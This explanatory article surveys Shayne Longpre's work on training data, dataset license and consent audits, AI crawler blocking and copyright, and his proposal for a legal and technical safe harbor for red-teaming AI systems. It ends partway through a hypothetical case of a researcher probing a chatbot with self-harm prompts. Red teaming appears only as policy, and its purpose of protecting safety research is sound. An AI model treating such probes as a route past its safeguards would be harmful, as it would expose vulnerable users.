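# Shayne Longpre on training data provenance and a safe harbor for independent AI evaluation

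## Shayne Longpre's career and his experiments on training data

Shayne Longpre is an AI researcher who studies what data language models are trained on and what access outsiders have to examine them. He founded the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group that audits training data, and led a 2024 open letter asking AI companies to protect independent researchers who test their systems. He did nearly all of this work with others, sometimes with dozens of co-authors.

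Longpre earned a BA in economics and an MS in computer science at Stanford, according to Stanford Law School's *Shayne Longpre* page. He worked at Apple from 2018 to 2021. Imagination in Action's *Shayne Longpre* page gives his title there as applied scientist. He began a PhD at MIT in 2021 and spent part of it as a student researcher at Google, whose chips ran his largest early experiments. In 2026 MIT Technology Review put him on its Innovators Under 35 list, in the artificial intelligence category. Announcing the award, MIT Media Lab (2026) described him as a recent PhD graduate of its Human Dynamics group, now at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

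A language model is a very large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of building one, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of web pages, books, code and other writing, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It can then continue a passage, but it does not reliably do what a user asks. Instruction tuning trains it further to follow requests, using examples of tasks written as instructions with good answers. In both stages, the model picks up facts and manners from the text rather than having them entered by hand, so the choice of text, which Longpre studies, matters a great deal.

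Outsiders rarely know what text a model was trained on. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, listed 17 well-known models and model families, from BERT to LLaMA, and noted what their developers had made public. For two of them, anyone could get the training set. For eight more, the sources were public but the final mixture was not, and for the remaining seven, including GPT-3 and PaLM, the data was closed. Developers who did describe their filtering seldom explained why they had chosen it or what difference it made. Parmar and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Data Everywhere*, likewise complained that companies credit their datasets for much of what their models can do but do not disclose how they built them.

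### What he learned from building models

At Apple, Longpre worked on question answering. He and two colleagues built MKQA, a 2020 benchmark, by having people translate 10,000 real search queries so that the same questions existed in 26 languages. A system's scores in Thai and Danish were then based on the same questions, which had rarely been true of earlier tests.

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) tested how a model answers when the text it is given contradicts what it learned in training. Longpre and his co-authors took passages that contained the answer to a question and replaced the answer with another name of the same kind. They then counted how often the model still gave the original answer, which was no longer in the passage. Models often did this, and larger models did it more often. Adding altered passages to the training examples made the models rely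 much more on the text they were given.

The Flan Collection, which he led at Google in 2023, applied that lesson to instruction tuning. The team gathered more than 1,800 tasks, then varied how they presented and balanced them, one choice at a time. Training on a mix of prompts with and without worked examples improved the model on both kinds by 2% or more. The resulting model, Flan-T5, beat models tuned on earlier public instruction collections by 3% to 17%, depending on the test.

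He had a smaller part in three related projects. *OctoPack* (2023) used the messages that programmers attach to their code changes as instructions for training coding models. *Mixture-of-Experts Meets Instruction Tuning* (2023) found that models that activate only some of their parameters for each token gain more from instruction tuning than ordinary models. Aya (2024), an open model from Cohere's research arm, extended instruction tuning to 101 languages.

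### A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data

Researchers can repeat instruction tuning many times with different data, but pretraining takes too much compute for that, which is one reason developers had mostly chosen their pretraining data by intuition and precedent. For the *Pretrainer's Guide*, the team trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each from scratch, changing only the data. Longpre led the project and wrote most of the code, Gregory Yauney led the evaluation of the filters, and Emily Reif led the analysis of the text.

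They used two public English datasets. C4 is a cleaned 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. The Pile combines 22 sources, including web pages, books, code, court opinions and biomedical papers. The experiments varied the age of the data, the filtering for quality and toxicity, and the mix of sources. For most tests, the team then gave every model the same further training (finetuning) on the task being tested, so any systematic difference in the scores had to come from pretraining.

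To test how the age of training data affects a model, the team pretrained four models on versions of C4 with cut-off dates in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They tested the models on five tasks whose examples carry dates, such as naming the outlet that published a news article or guessing a politician's party from tweets. Each year between the pretraining data and the test data lowered scores by 0.41 points on average. Each year between the finetuning data and the test data lowered them by 2.84 points, but finetuning on examples from the right year did not cancel the pretraining effect. On news from 2010, the model with the 2013 data scored 93.7% and the one with the 2022 data scored 90.5%, although both had been finetuned on 2010 articles.

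So newer data is not always better, although performance fell more when the test was newer than the data than when it was older. A comparison between an old model and a new one therefore depends partly on the age of the test. The effect nearly disappeared in models of 20 million parameters, and Longpre and colleagues concluded that larger models are more sensitive to the age of their data, though two model sizes are weak evidence for a trend.

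**Mix of sources.** The team sorted the Pile into nine domains, trained nine models, each without one of the domains, and compared them on 27 question-answering datasets. Leaving out Common Crawl, about 27% of the data, lowered the average score by 4.8%. Leaving out books, only 7% of the data, lowered it by 2.7%, more than leaving out any of the larger specialist collections did. Removing biomedical papers lowered scores on biomedical questions, but removing academic papers raised the score on academic questions by 2.2%, while removing Common Crawl lowered it by 5.9%. This is partly because the academic questions are mostly about school-level science, which the open web covers well. The results might have been different on a test built from research papers.

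The quality filter was a classifier Google had used for its PaLM model. It scores a document by how closely it resembles Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Removing the worst 9% of C4 by this measure raised the model's average question-answering score by 2.5%, even though it had less text to learn from. Stricter filtering helped less, but a model trained on less than half of C4 still scored slightly higher than one trained on all of it.

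Performance improved most on questions in academic and biomedical fields, by about 6% at the mildest filter setting, even though the classifier gives text in those fields low quality scores. Performance on questions about books fell at every setting, although books score high. The models trained on filtered data also produced more toxic text, by 7% to 11%. Longpre and colleagues took these results to mean that a single scale of quality is too crude, and they urged developers to use several.

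**Toxicity.** The team scored documents with Perspective, a Google service that rates from 0 to 1 how likely readers are to find a text insulting, profane or threatening. They removed documents above a chosen score, except in one "inverse" run, where they removed the *least* toxic documents. The table shows the results for C4 as percentage changes from the unfiltered model.

| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | Producing toxic text | Recognizing toxic text | Answering questions |
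|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (below 0.06) | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | 0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |

The filter made models less likely to produce toxic text. The team gave each model harmless opening lines and sampled 25 continuations of each. The chance that at least one was toxic fell from 41.8% with no filter to 19.8% with the strictest one. But the strictest filter also made the model worse at identifying abuse, a skill needed for content moderation, because it had seen fewer examples in training. On the hardest of the four recognition tests, its score fell from 84.2 to 75.6, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

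Longpre and colleagues suggested that the filtered models may have done worse on ordinary questions simply because they had less text to learn from. Less text cannot be the only reason, because a quality filter that removed 27% of the same dataset raised the question-answering score by 1.2%, while a toxicity filter that removed 24% lowered it by 2.0%. Their analysis of the documents points to another cause, which is that a strict toxicity filter removes a good deal of long, competent prose. In C4, documents with high toxicity scores were about two and a half times as long as average and rated higher for quality than documents with low scores. In the Pile, books were the most profane and sexually explicit domain and also among the best written.

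The filtering method also mattered. C4's creators had dropped every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities. In these experiments, the same list removed 21% of the documents and cut toxic output by about 26%. The classifier, with a threshold of 0.5, removed 24% of the documents and cut toxic output by 35%, with the same damage to recognition.

Based on these results, Longpre and colleagues recommended, against common practice, keeping toxic material in pretraining so that the model learns to recognize it, and curbing the model's own toxic output later through instruction tuning or controls on what it generates. The experiments on the 28 models do not test that advice, because the team measured toxic output straight after pretraining. The evidence for their suggestion of an inverse filter for moderation models is even weaker. The filter's best gain on a recognition test was 2.0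 points, from 91.2 to 93.2, but in the paper's separate results for quality filtering, the unfiltered C4 model scores 93.1 on the same test. Differences of a point or two are probably noise, but the steep fall in toxic output and the drop in recognition at the strictest setting are too large to be noise.

The team could afford to train each model only once, which makes such noise hard to estimate. The models were small even by the standards of 2023, and all the data was in English and from 2022 or earlier. Except in the toxic-output tests, every result comes from finetuned models, whereas most people now just prompt models. Perspective is also a commercial service that can change without notice, so the toxicity scores may be impossible to reproduce exactly.

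Parmar and colleagues later followed the recommendation to use more than one measure. They tested existing methods at each step of building a pretraining set, then labeled web pages by toxicity, quality, domain and type of speech, and used the labels together to refine the set. Longpre and a broad group of co-authors compiled the *Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) for people who build models without a large research team. The guide covers more than 250 tools and resources for finding, cleaning and documenting data, and for training, testing and releasing a model.

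### Scaling across languages

The *Pretrainer's Guide* ended by noting that developers can try many values of a simple setting but cannot pretrain a new model for every possible dataset. They therefore need a way to predict what a change in the data will do. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) developed such a method for one kind of change, the mix of languages. The study used 774 training runs, with models from 10 million to 8 billion parameters and text in more than 400 languages.

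Its starting point is a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of text it learns from. The standard version is

error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. With several languages it is unclear what to count as D, since Spanish text may help a model with Portuguese and do little for its Japanese. Longpre and colleagues replaced D with an "effective" amount of data. Text in the target language counts in full, text in the languages that most often accompany it in training counts at a separate weight for each, and everything else shares one further weight. Text that the model sees repeatedly counts for less each time.

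They tested the formula on language mixtures they had not used to fit it. It scored 0.82 on a measure of fit where 1 is perfect, against 0.61 for the standard law and 0.70 for an earlier multilingual one. The gap was wider for the largest models, where the new formula scored 0.89 and both older ones scored below zero, meaning their predictions were worse than guessing the average every time.

The team also used the runs to compare how much languages help each other across 1,444 pairings. They measured 80 pairings directly and estimated the rest from other training signals. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison, and French for 16. A shared script helped more than a shared language family. Help often went only one way, and across all pairs, the benefit one language gave another did not predict the benefit it got in return.

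Adding languages also uses up some of a model's capacity, which researchers call the curse of multilinguality. *ATLAS* estimates that the effect is mild. To cover four times as many languages with no loss in the existing ones, a developer needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. That is about 32% less text per language, because training on one language also improves the model somewhat in others. The estimate assumes equal amounts of text in every language, which few real collections come close to.

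A developer who wants a good model in a single language can train one from scratch or finetune an existing multilingual model. Longpre and colleagues compared the two approaches in eight languages. Finetuning produced better models at first in all eight, and training from scratch overtook it only after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The team could not explain why the crossover point varied so much. It would also shift with a different starting model, and a developer would need to know what data that model was trained on to judge the size of the shift.

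## The Data Provenance Initiative's audits of licenses and consent

Developers who build on someone else's dataset or model often have no record of what went into it. Longpre and Robert Mahari, then a doctoral student at MIT and a law student at Harvard, launched the Data Provenance Initiative in September 2023 to reconstruct those records. A dataset's provenance is where its text came from, who made it, how they changed it and on what terms others may use it.

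The Initiative's volunteers include machine learning researchers and lawyers. They start with the copy of a dataset that people download, then trace it back through code repositories and academic papers to the websites, people or AI models that produced the text. At each stage they note the creators and any conditions of use. The work is slow. For the first audit, they went through about 500 papers just to find the original sources.

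### The license audit

*The Data Provenance Initiative* audits 1,858 finetuning datasets in 44 popular collections. Mahari, Chen and colleagues released it as a preprint in 2023, and Nature Machine Intelligence published it in August 2024. MIT News named Mahari and Longpre as co-lead authors.

For each dataset, the volunteers gathered every license listed on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, three sites where researchers share code and data. They then looked for a license that the creators had clearly attached to the data itself rather than to the software published with it. Where a dataset had several licenses, they used the strictest. The table compares their results with the labels on Hugging Face.

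| Terms the volunteers found | Datasets | Hugging Face label allows commercial use | No label | Label limits use to non-commercial or academic work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use allowed | 856 | 176 | 677 | 3 |
| No license found | 570 | 164 | 395 | 11 |
| Non-commercial only | 352 | 113 | 152 | 87 |
| Academic only | 80 | 9 | 65 | 6 |

Hugging Face listed no license for 69% of the datasets, Papers with Code for 70% and GitHub for 72%. The initiative's volunteers reduced the share with no identified license to 31%. Of the 432 datasets with a restriction, Hugging Face listed 122 as open to commercial use and gave no terms for another 217. Often someone had mistaken the code's license for the data's.

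Mahari and colleagues report that Hugging Face's labels were too permissive in 27% of cases. That figure includes the 217 blanks and 164 datasets that had a commercial label even though the volunteers could find no license. Labels that contradict a known restriction make up less than 7% of the total. Blanks still cause harm, because a cautious company cannot tell whether the creators set no conditions or somebody failed to copy them.

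The programming model WizardCoder shows how a restriction can get lost. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. In 2023 a programmer used an OpenAI model to write Code Alpaca, a set of about 20,000 coding exercises with answers. WizardCoder's developers used another OpenAI model to rewrite and expand that set, trained their model on the result, and released the model under a license that allowed commercial use. A company downloading WizardCoder sees only that last license. OpenAI's condition is in its contract with whoever ran the original queries, and the file of exercises doesn't include it. When someone combines such a file with hundreds of others, the documentation may omit even its name.

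It is much less clear whether anyone broke the law here. OpenAI's terms are a contract, so they may not bind people who never agreed to them. Dataset creators can license only the rights they hold, and many mostly compile what others wrote. Mahari and colleagues acknowledged both problems and counted OpenAI's terms as a non-commercial license for simplicity. Their audit is good evidence of what creators asked for, but it doesn't settle what a court would enforce.

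That choice affects another of their findings. Datasets with non-commercial terms covered an average of 3.4 types of task, compared with 1.7 for commercially usable ones. AI models had generated 45.5% of the non-commercial datasets and 12.8% of the commercially usable ones. The non-commercial share of new datasets rose from about 20% in earlier years to 61% in 2023. A company that obeys every label therefore has less varied data to choose from, but the gap would shrink if OpenAI's terms turned out not to bind third parties.

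A later and much larger study suggests that license terms are also lost when developers use models in applications. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the cases where an application used a model, the developers had replaced the model's restrictive clauses with permissive terms.

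### Consent in Crisis

The creators of a finetuning dataset can choose a license for it, but pretraining text comes from millions of websites, most of which went online before anyone thought of training AI on them. The owners of these sites can object mainly through robots.txt or their terms of service. Robots.txt is a plain text file that names a crawler (a program that automatically collects web pages) and lists the pages it should not collect. OpenAI's training crawler is called GPTBot, Common Crawl's is CCBot and Google Search's is Googlebot. The convention dates from the mid-1990s, and crawlers follow it voluntarily. Terms of service are a contract in ordinary prose. They can make finer distinctions, such as allowing search engines but not AI training, though most crawlers ignore them.

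In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) studied both signals on about 14,000 web domains. They took the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text to each of three open training collections: C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, all of which contain filtered pages from Common Crawl. Removing overlaps left 3,950 domains. They added 10,000 chosen at random from the 10.1 million that appear in all three collections. They used the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of web pages, to get monthly versions of each site's robots.txt and terms from January 2016 to April 2024. Software sorted the terms by what they prohibited, and paid annotators labeled the sites' content and purpose.

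Sites with a full robots.txt block held about 1% of the text in the three collections in mid-2023 and 5% to 7% by April 2024. Among the top sources, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, depending on the collection. The rise began just after OpenAI and Google announced names that site owners could use to block their AI crawlers. The increase was largest for news sites, with nearly 45% of the news text in the top sources blocked by April 2024, up from 3% a year earlier.

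The overall share is much lower because the top sources are unusual. Half are news sites, and many others are forums or encyclopedias. Such sites have advertising or subscriptions to protect and staff to maintain a robots.txt file. In the random sample, 71% of sites belonged to organizations or individuals. A restrictive robots.txt appeared on 26.5% of the top domains and 3.4% of the random ones. The collections draw on tens of millions of domains, and most of their text comes from small sites. If about 28% of C4's top-source text is restricted and about 3% of the rest, an overall figure of 5% implies that the top sources supply less than a tenth of C4. This estimate is rough because the 3% counts sites, not words, but it shows how both the 28% and the 5% can be right. The 28% matters more to a developer who wants recent, professionally edited text.

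Longpre and colleagues' counting method makes the losses look larger than they were for most companies. They counted text as "restricted" if its site barred *at least one* crawler on a list that covered Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. In C4's top sources, blocks on OpenAI covered 25.9% of the text, compared with 9.8% for Google's AI crawler and 4.1% for Meta's. The blocks affect only later crawls by companies that respect them, so they removed no text from C4, which dates from 2019.

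Terms of service were stricter than robots.txt, restricting crawling or AI use for about 45% of the text in C4. This estimate relies on a small random sample of sites and is much less certain than the one for robots.txt. For RefinedWeb, the estimate was 53%, plus or minus 30 percentage points.

A site's terms of service and its robots.txt often conflict. About 51% of the top domains had restrictive terms but only 26.5% had a restrictive robots.txt, so at least about a quarter had restrictive terms without fully blocking crawlers in robots.txt. Other sites prohibited only commercial use in their terms but blocked crawlers altogether, including academic ones, because robots.txt cannot distinguish between uses. On 4.5% of sites, robots.txt blocked "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web", which Anthropic did not recognize as its own crawlers, but did not block its real crawler, ClaudeBot.

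Robots.txt is a poor measure of consent. The person who edits the file is often not the author of the text, especially on forums and social media. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat the absence of a block as permission. The site's owner may not have chosen the settings either. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) examines how much these settings depend on the platform that hosts a site, and cites an estimate that publishing and search-optimization tools generate at least 10% of robots.txt files. A sudden rise in blocking could therefore reflect a few companies changing a default setting.

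### Speech, video and a common standard

Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) next extended the Initiative's audit to speech and video in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*. They traced 3,916 datasets, including 95 of speech and 104 of video, and compared each dataset's license with the terms of its sources. Only a quarter of the text datasets and a third of the speech and video datasets had non-commercial licenses. But 99.8% of the text, 78% of the speech and 99% of the video came from datasets with a non-commercial restriction on at least one source. These percentages are so high partly because one restricted source is enough to count a whole dataset. For text, the restriction was often a ban by OpenAI or another AI company on building competing models. For speech and video, it was often a website's terms. YouTube alone supplied about 70% of the hours, and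 it forbids outsiders to crawl the site, even for videos whose creators chose a permissive license. Organizations in Africa and South America accounted for less than 0.2% of the material in each medium, and the concentration of dataset creators in a few countries had not fallen significantly since 2013.

*Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (2024), a position paper by Longpre, Mahari and six co-authors, compares the available remedies. Watermarks and cryptographic signatures can show where an image or recording came from, but they don't cover privacy or permitted uses, and people can remove some watermarks. Opt-out files and registries record a creator's wishes, but each AI company has to write software to read them and may choose not to. Standard documentation forms, such as datasheets, hold far more detail, but dataset creators fill them in unevenly. Larger libraries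 of datasets tend to be less accurate. Hugging Face's is vast and often wrong, while the Initiative's own is reliable but depends on expert labor and covers little. The paper calls for one standard that combines these records and stays with the data as people repackage it. It also suggests legal protection for companies that disclose their sources, since disclosure now exposes them to lawsuits. The paper doesn't settle who would pay to keep the records accurate, and it warns that a burdensome standard could favor the largest companies.

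### Whether training needs permission

A missing license matters less if the law lets developers use the data anyway. In the US, the fair use doctrine allows some copying of copyrighted works without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user copied and the effect on the market for the original.

Mahari and Longpre argued in *Discit ergo est* (2024) that this test favors training on ordinary web text but not on data made for AI. Bloggers write for readers, so training a model on their posts serves a very different purpose and barely affects the market for the blog. They expected courts to generally accept such training, as long as the model does not retain and reproduce much of the text. Questions and example answers written for finetuning, however, have no purpose except training. A developer who takes them without permission uses them exactly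 as their creators intended, and may deprive those creators of a sale. The model also learns to imitate how the answers are written, whereas from web text it mostly learns facts and general patterns of language, which copyright does not protect.

Many datasets combine both sorts of material. For SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, paid workers wrote more than 100,000 questions about passages from 536 Wikipedia articles. Its creators can claim rights in the questions but not in the passages. The argument about lost sales is also weaker than it looks, because academic institutions helped create 69% of the datasets, by the Initiative's own count, and usually give their data away. Mahari and Longpre reply that 23% of the datasets have research or non-commercial licenses, and that their creators might sell commercial rights if the law gave them such rights.

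The main rulings so far concern books, but they fit the part of their argument about web text. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), a federal judge in California held that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic, where Longpre now works, later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Two days after the *Bartz* ruling, another judge of the same court ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* because the writers who sued had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. He warned that developers could lose other cases if AI-written works flooded the market for the originals.

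Neither case involved data made for AI. Perhaps the closest ruling is *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (February 2025), in which a federal judge in Delaware rejected Ross's fair use defense for training a legal search tool on its rival's case summaries. The summaries were written for lawyers, so the decision supports the point about competition more than the one about purpose. Ross appealed.

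*Consent in Crisis* also has some evidence on whether chatbots compete with publishers. News made up nearly 40% of the text in C4's top sources, but fewer than 1% of a sample of ChatGPT conversations were about news. Longpre and colleagues cautioned against treating this as an argument for fair use. The conversations came from volunteers on a technical website in 2023 and 2024, and chatbots have since become a common way to search the web, so the figure is a poor guide to competition now.

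### Blocking and the open web

Longpre set out his view of the conflict in a 2025 essay for MIT Technology Review, *AI crawler wars threaten to make the web more closed for everyone*. He pointed out that search engines, archives, security monitors, accessibility tools and academic researchers all depend on crawlers. He called it understandable that websites were fighting back against AI companies, but feared they would use logins, paywalls and access fees that also shut out everyone else.

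His audit had already found signs of this. More than 10,000 research articles cite Common Crawl, yet blocks on its crawler covered 13.3% of the text in C4's top sources, the same share as blocks on Anthropic's. Reddit later told the Internet Archive that it would block the archive's crawler. According to Techdirt's *We're Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI*, Reddit was trying to sell AI companies licenses to its posts and worried that they were taking the posts from the archive's copies.

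Blocking crawlers is one of the few bargaining tools publishers have. Search engines send readers back to the sites they crawl, but AI tools send very few, as Allyn explained for NPR in *Artificial intelligence web crawlers are running amok*. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites mid-2025 figures from Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic. Google's search crawler collected about 14 pages for every visitor it sent back, while OpenAI's collected 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000. Cloudflare sells protection against crawlers, so it has an interest in these numbers, but the gap is too wide to dismiss. Refusing access can also lead to a deal. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found news sites that blocked every popular AI crawler except the one run by a company with a license.

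The publishers' case against AI companies is strong, and a robots.txt file that names only AI crawlers does researchers little direct harm. Longpre's worry applies much better to sites that block every crawler they have not approved. *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026) reported that Reuters and Time now do this. Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025. A researcher studying a thousand news sites that block unapproved crawlers may need permission from each one. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that sites should be able to state which uses they accept, for example search and archiving but not commercial training. That would let publishers keep their leverage without shutting out archives, provided that crawlers complied.

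Recent counts suggest that site owners do make such distinctions when crawlers have separate names. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* covered the 10,000 most popular websites and could read robots.txt on 6,368. Of those, 16.8% blocked GPTBot, but only 6.7% blocked OpenAI's search crawler. AnswerIndex had first put the GPTBot figure at 25.2% because it counted sites that refused to show their robots.txt as blocking all crawlers. Other estimates also vary. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found GPTBot fully blocked on 10.6% of the top million sites in August and September 2025, while *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* (2026), by Zyte, which sells web-scraping tools, put the share of top sites closed to AI crawlers at nearly 40%.

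*Consent in Crisis* forecast that full blocks would cover another 2% to 4% of the three collections' text by April 2025. The counts by AnswerIndex and by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not test this forecast because they count sites, not text. The pressure on quality that Longpre and colleagues predicted seems real. *Who sets the consent signal?* cites a finding that 60% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file use it to block at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. A developer who obeys robots.txt may therefore end up with a worse selection of news than one who ignores it.

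Some crawlers ignore robots.txt. In August 2025 Cloudflare documented that the AI search company Perplexity was using undeclared identities to fetch pages from sites that had blocked its crawler, as *terms.txt* (2026) recounts. Techdirt objected that opening one page at a user's request is not the same as harvesting a site for training. But the problem extends beyond Perplexity, and *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cites research showing that crawlers obey robots.txt rules less often when the rules are stricter. Where crawlers ignore the rules, the shares in *Consent in Crisis* overstate how much data AI companies lost, because they measure what site owners asked for.

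### Disclosure rules and other sources of data

These signals carry more legal weight in the EU, where copyright holders can reserve their works from commercial data mining in machine-readable form. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and older models have until August 2027. The European Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026. The Commission's template asks for the main datasets and, for scraped text, the top 10% of domains by amount collected, with a lower requirement for small companies. A large publisher could use the summary to check whether a developer had used its site, but not to find out which articles were taken. The summary also would not reveal a license that someone had dropped when copying a dataset earlier.

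Longpre has also co-authored two projects that try to avoid the dispute. The Common Pile (2025), led by Nikhil Kandpal, Brian Lester and Colin Raffel, is an eight-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, code, old books and government documents. The team left out sources whose licenses they did not trust, a problem the first audit had measured. Two 7-billion-parameter models trained on this text performed about as well as the same-size versions of Meta's first two Llama models, which used similar amounts of computing power. The result shows that open text is enough to train a useful model, but it does not show that a leading model is possible, because those Llama models date from 2023.

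FlexOlmo (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, is for owners who will not release their data at all. Each owner trains a separate module on its own computers, alongside a fixed copy of a shared public model, and hands over only the module. Developers can combine the modules without training on everyone's data together, because each module has learned to work with the same public model. In the team's tests, adding the modules improved on the public model by 41% on average. Owners can also withdraw by having the developer remove their module, after which the model no longer draws on their data. A module can still leak some of the text it learned from, so owners of sensitive material need extra protection during training, which may make the module less useful.

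## The proposal for a legal and technical safe harbor

The Initiative's audits used material that anyone could download or look up, but a researcher studying how a finished model behaves usually needs an account with the company that runs it and has to accept the company's rules. In early 2024 those rules forbade many of the tests that reveal safety flaws. A usage policy lists what customers may not ask a system to do, and the terms of service let the company sue anyone who breaks it or close their account. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon has to ask it, which is an example of red teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its flaws.

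Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argued that rules written to stop criminals were also stopping researchers. The paper has 23 authors, with Longpre first, followed by Sayash Kapoor of Princeton and Kevin Klyman of Stanford, who contributed equally. The group knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. They withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers cannot tell how many cases there were or what the researchers had done.

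The paper describes the case of Reid Southen, an artist and one of its co-authors. He and the researcher Gary Marcus reported that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", meaning it produced near-copies of copyrighted images. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. The company gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open a new account. Midjourney added a warning to its terms for users who knowingly infringe copyright and cost it money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You." The warning doesn't mention researchers, but it could apply to them, because testing for plagiarism involves trying to get infringing images.

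### What the companies' policies covered

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies. The table shows their findings on legal protection and how the companies enforced their rules.

| Company and system | Legal protection for testers | Describes how it enforces its rules | Gives reasons when it blocks a request | Allows appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Security research and some academic safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
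| Google, Gemini | None | No | Some | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 | Security research only, at its sole discretion | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection, Inflection-1 | None | No | Some | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 2 | Security research only, at its sole discretion | No | No | No |
| Midjourney, version 6 | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere, Command | Permits stress testing but makes no legal promise | No | No | No |

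The entry for Google is doubtful, because elsewhere the paper includes it among the companies with some protection for security research.

Existing protections came from cybersecurity, where companies have long invited outsiders to report bugs and often pay them for it. They covered problems such as a stranger getting into someone else's account. A chatbot that writes hate speech or gives bomb-making instructions is a different sort of problem because it involves no break-in. Even for security research, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion for whether you are acting in good faith", so they could deny protection to a researcher whose findings embarrassed them.

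Some companies ran access programs for researchers, but they chose the participants themselves and often didn't tell applicants they had been rejected. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped.

### The two promises

The proposal takes its definition of good faith from a 2022 US Department of Justice policy on security research. The tester must be trying only to find or fix a flaw, must work in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use the results mainly to improve safety or security. Longpre and colleagues extended this definition to any behavior that a company's usage policy forbids.

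In the legal safe harbor, a company promises not to bring or threaten legal action against good-faith researchers who follow its published rules for reporting flaws. Including threats matters, because a lawyer's letter may be enough to make a graduate student drop a project. The promise has four clauses:

- The company will not sue under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to get around technical locks on copyrighted works. Software is a copyrighted work, so a company might argue that bypassing a model's safeguards breaks this law.
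- It treats the research as "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows lawsuits over access to a computer without permission or beyond what the owner permitted.
- It waives any of its own terms that would forbid the research, for that purpose only.
- If someone else sues the researcher, the company will take steps to make known that the work was in good faith. The clause contains no promise to pay the researcher's legal costs.

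The paper cites no case of an AI company suing a safety researcher, but it notes that security researchers have faced claims under the computer-access law. It also notes that OpenAI tried to get a New York Times lawsuit dismissed by alleging that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to gather evidence.

The technical safe harbor covers researchers' accounts and is worded less strongly than the legal one. A company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research. It would not restrict research on the grounds that the results might hurt its interests, and it would run an access program with independent, transparent and prompt review of proposals. If it restricted an account, it would offer a transparent appeal and reinstate researchers it had wrongly penalized.

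In return, researchers may test only the systems the company has listed, and they must report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They must not disrupt the service, destroy data or invade anyone's privacy. If a flaw exposes other people's data, they must stop testing, report it at once and delete their copies.

Companies need a way to tell researchers from people who merely claim to be researchers, and Longpre and colleagues proposed two. In the first, universities, nonprofits or a public body review researchers beforehand. Each organization gets its own access key and is responsible for any misuse traced to that key. Meta had already shared social media data through the University of Michigan in a similar way. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that a company could undermine this system by choosing only a few friendly partners. The second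 is to review suspensions afterwards, through an appeal with published criteria, a deadline of perhaps 30 days and ideally an independent reviewer.

The paper's appendix combines the two. Researchers register their names, access keys, topics and timetable in advance. When the company's filters flag an account, staff check it against the register. They may suspend an unregistered account. If the account is registered, they check whether the prompts fit the plan and whether the researcher belongs to a recognized institution. Southen would probably have failed the institution check. This version is easier to run, but it excludes independent artists and journalists unless an organization vouches for them.

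### How the promises would work in one case

Suppose a doctoral student wants to know whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice to people who say they want to harm themselves. She sends it several hundred prompts, many of which violate the company's usage policy, and finds that it often does. The company's filters flag her account, and the company suspends it. She reports the flaw, waits 90 days and publishes her findings.

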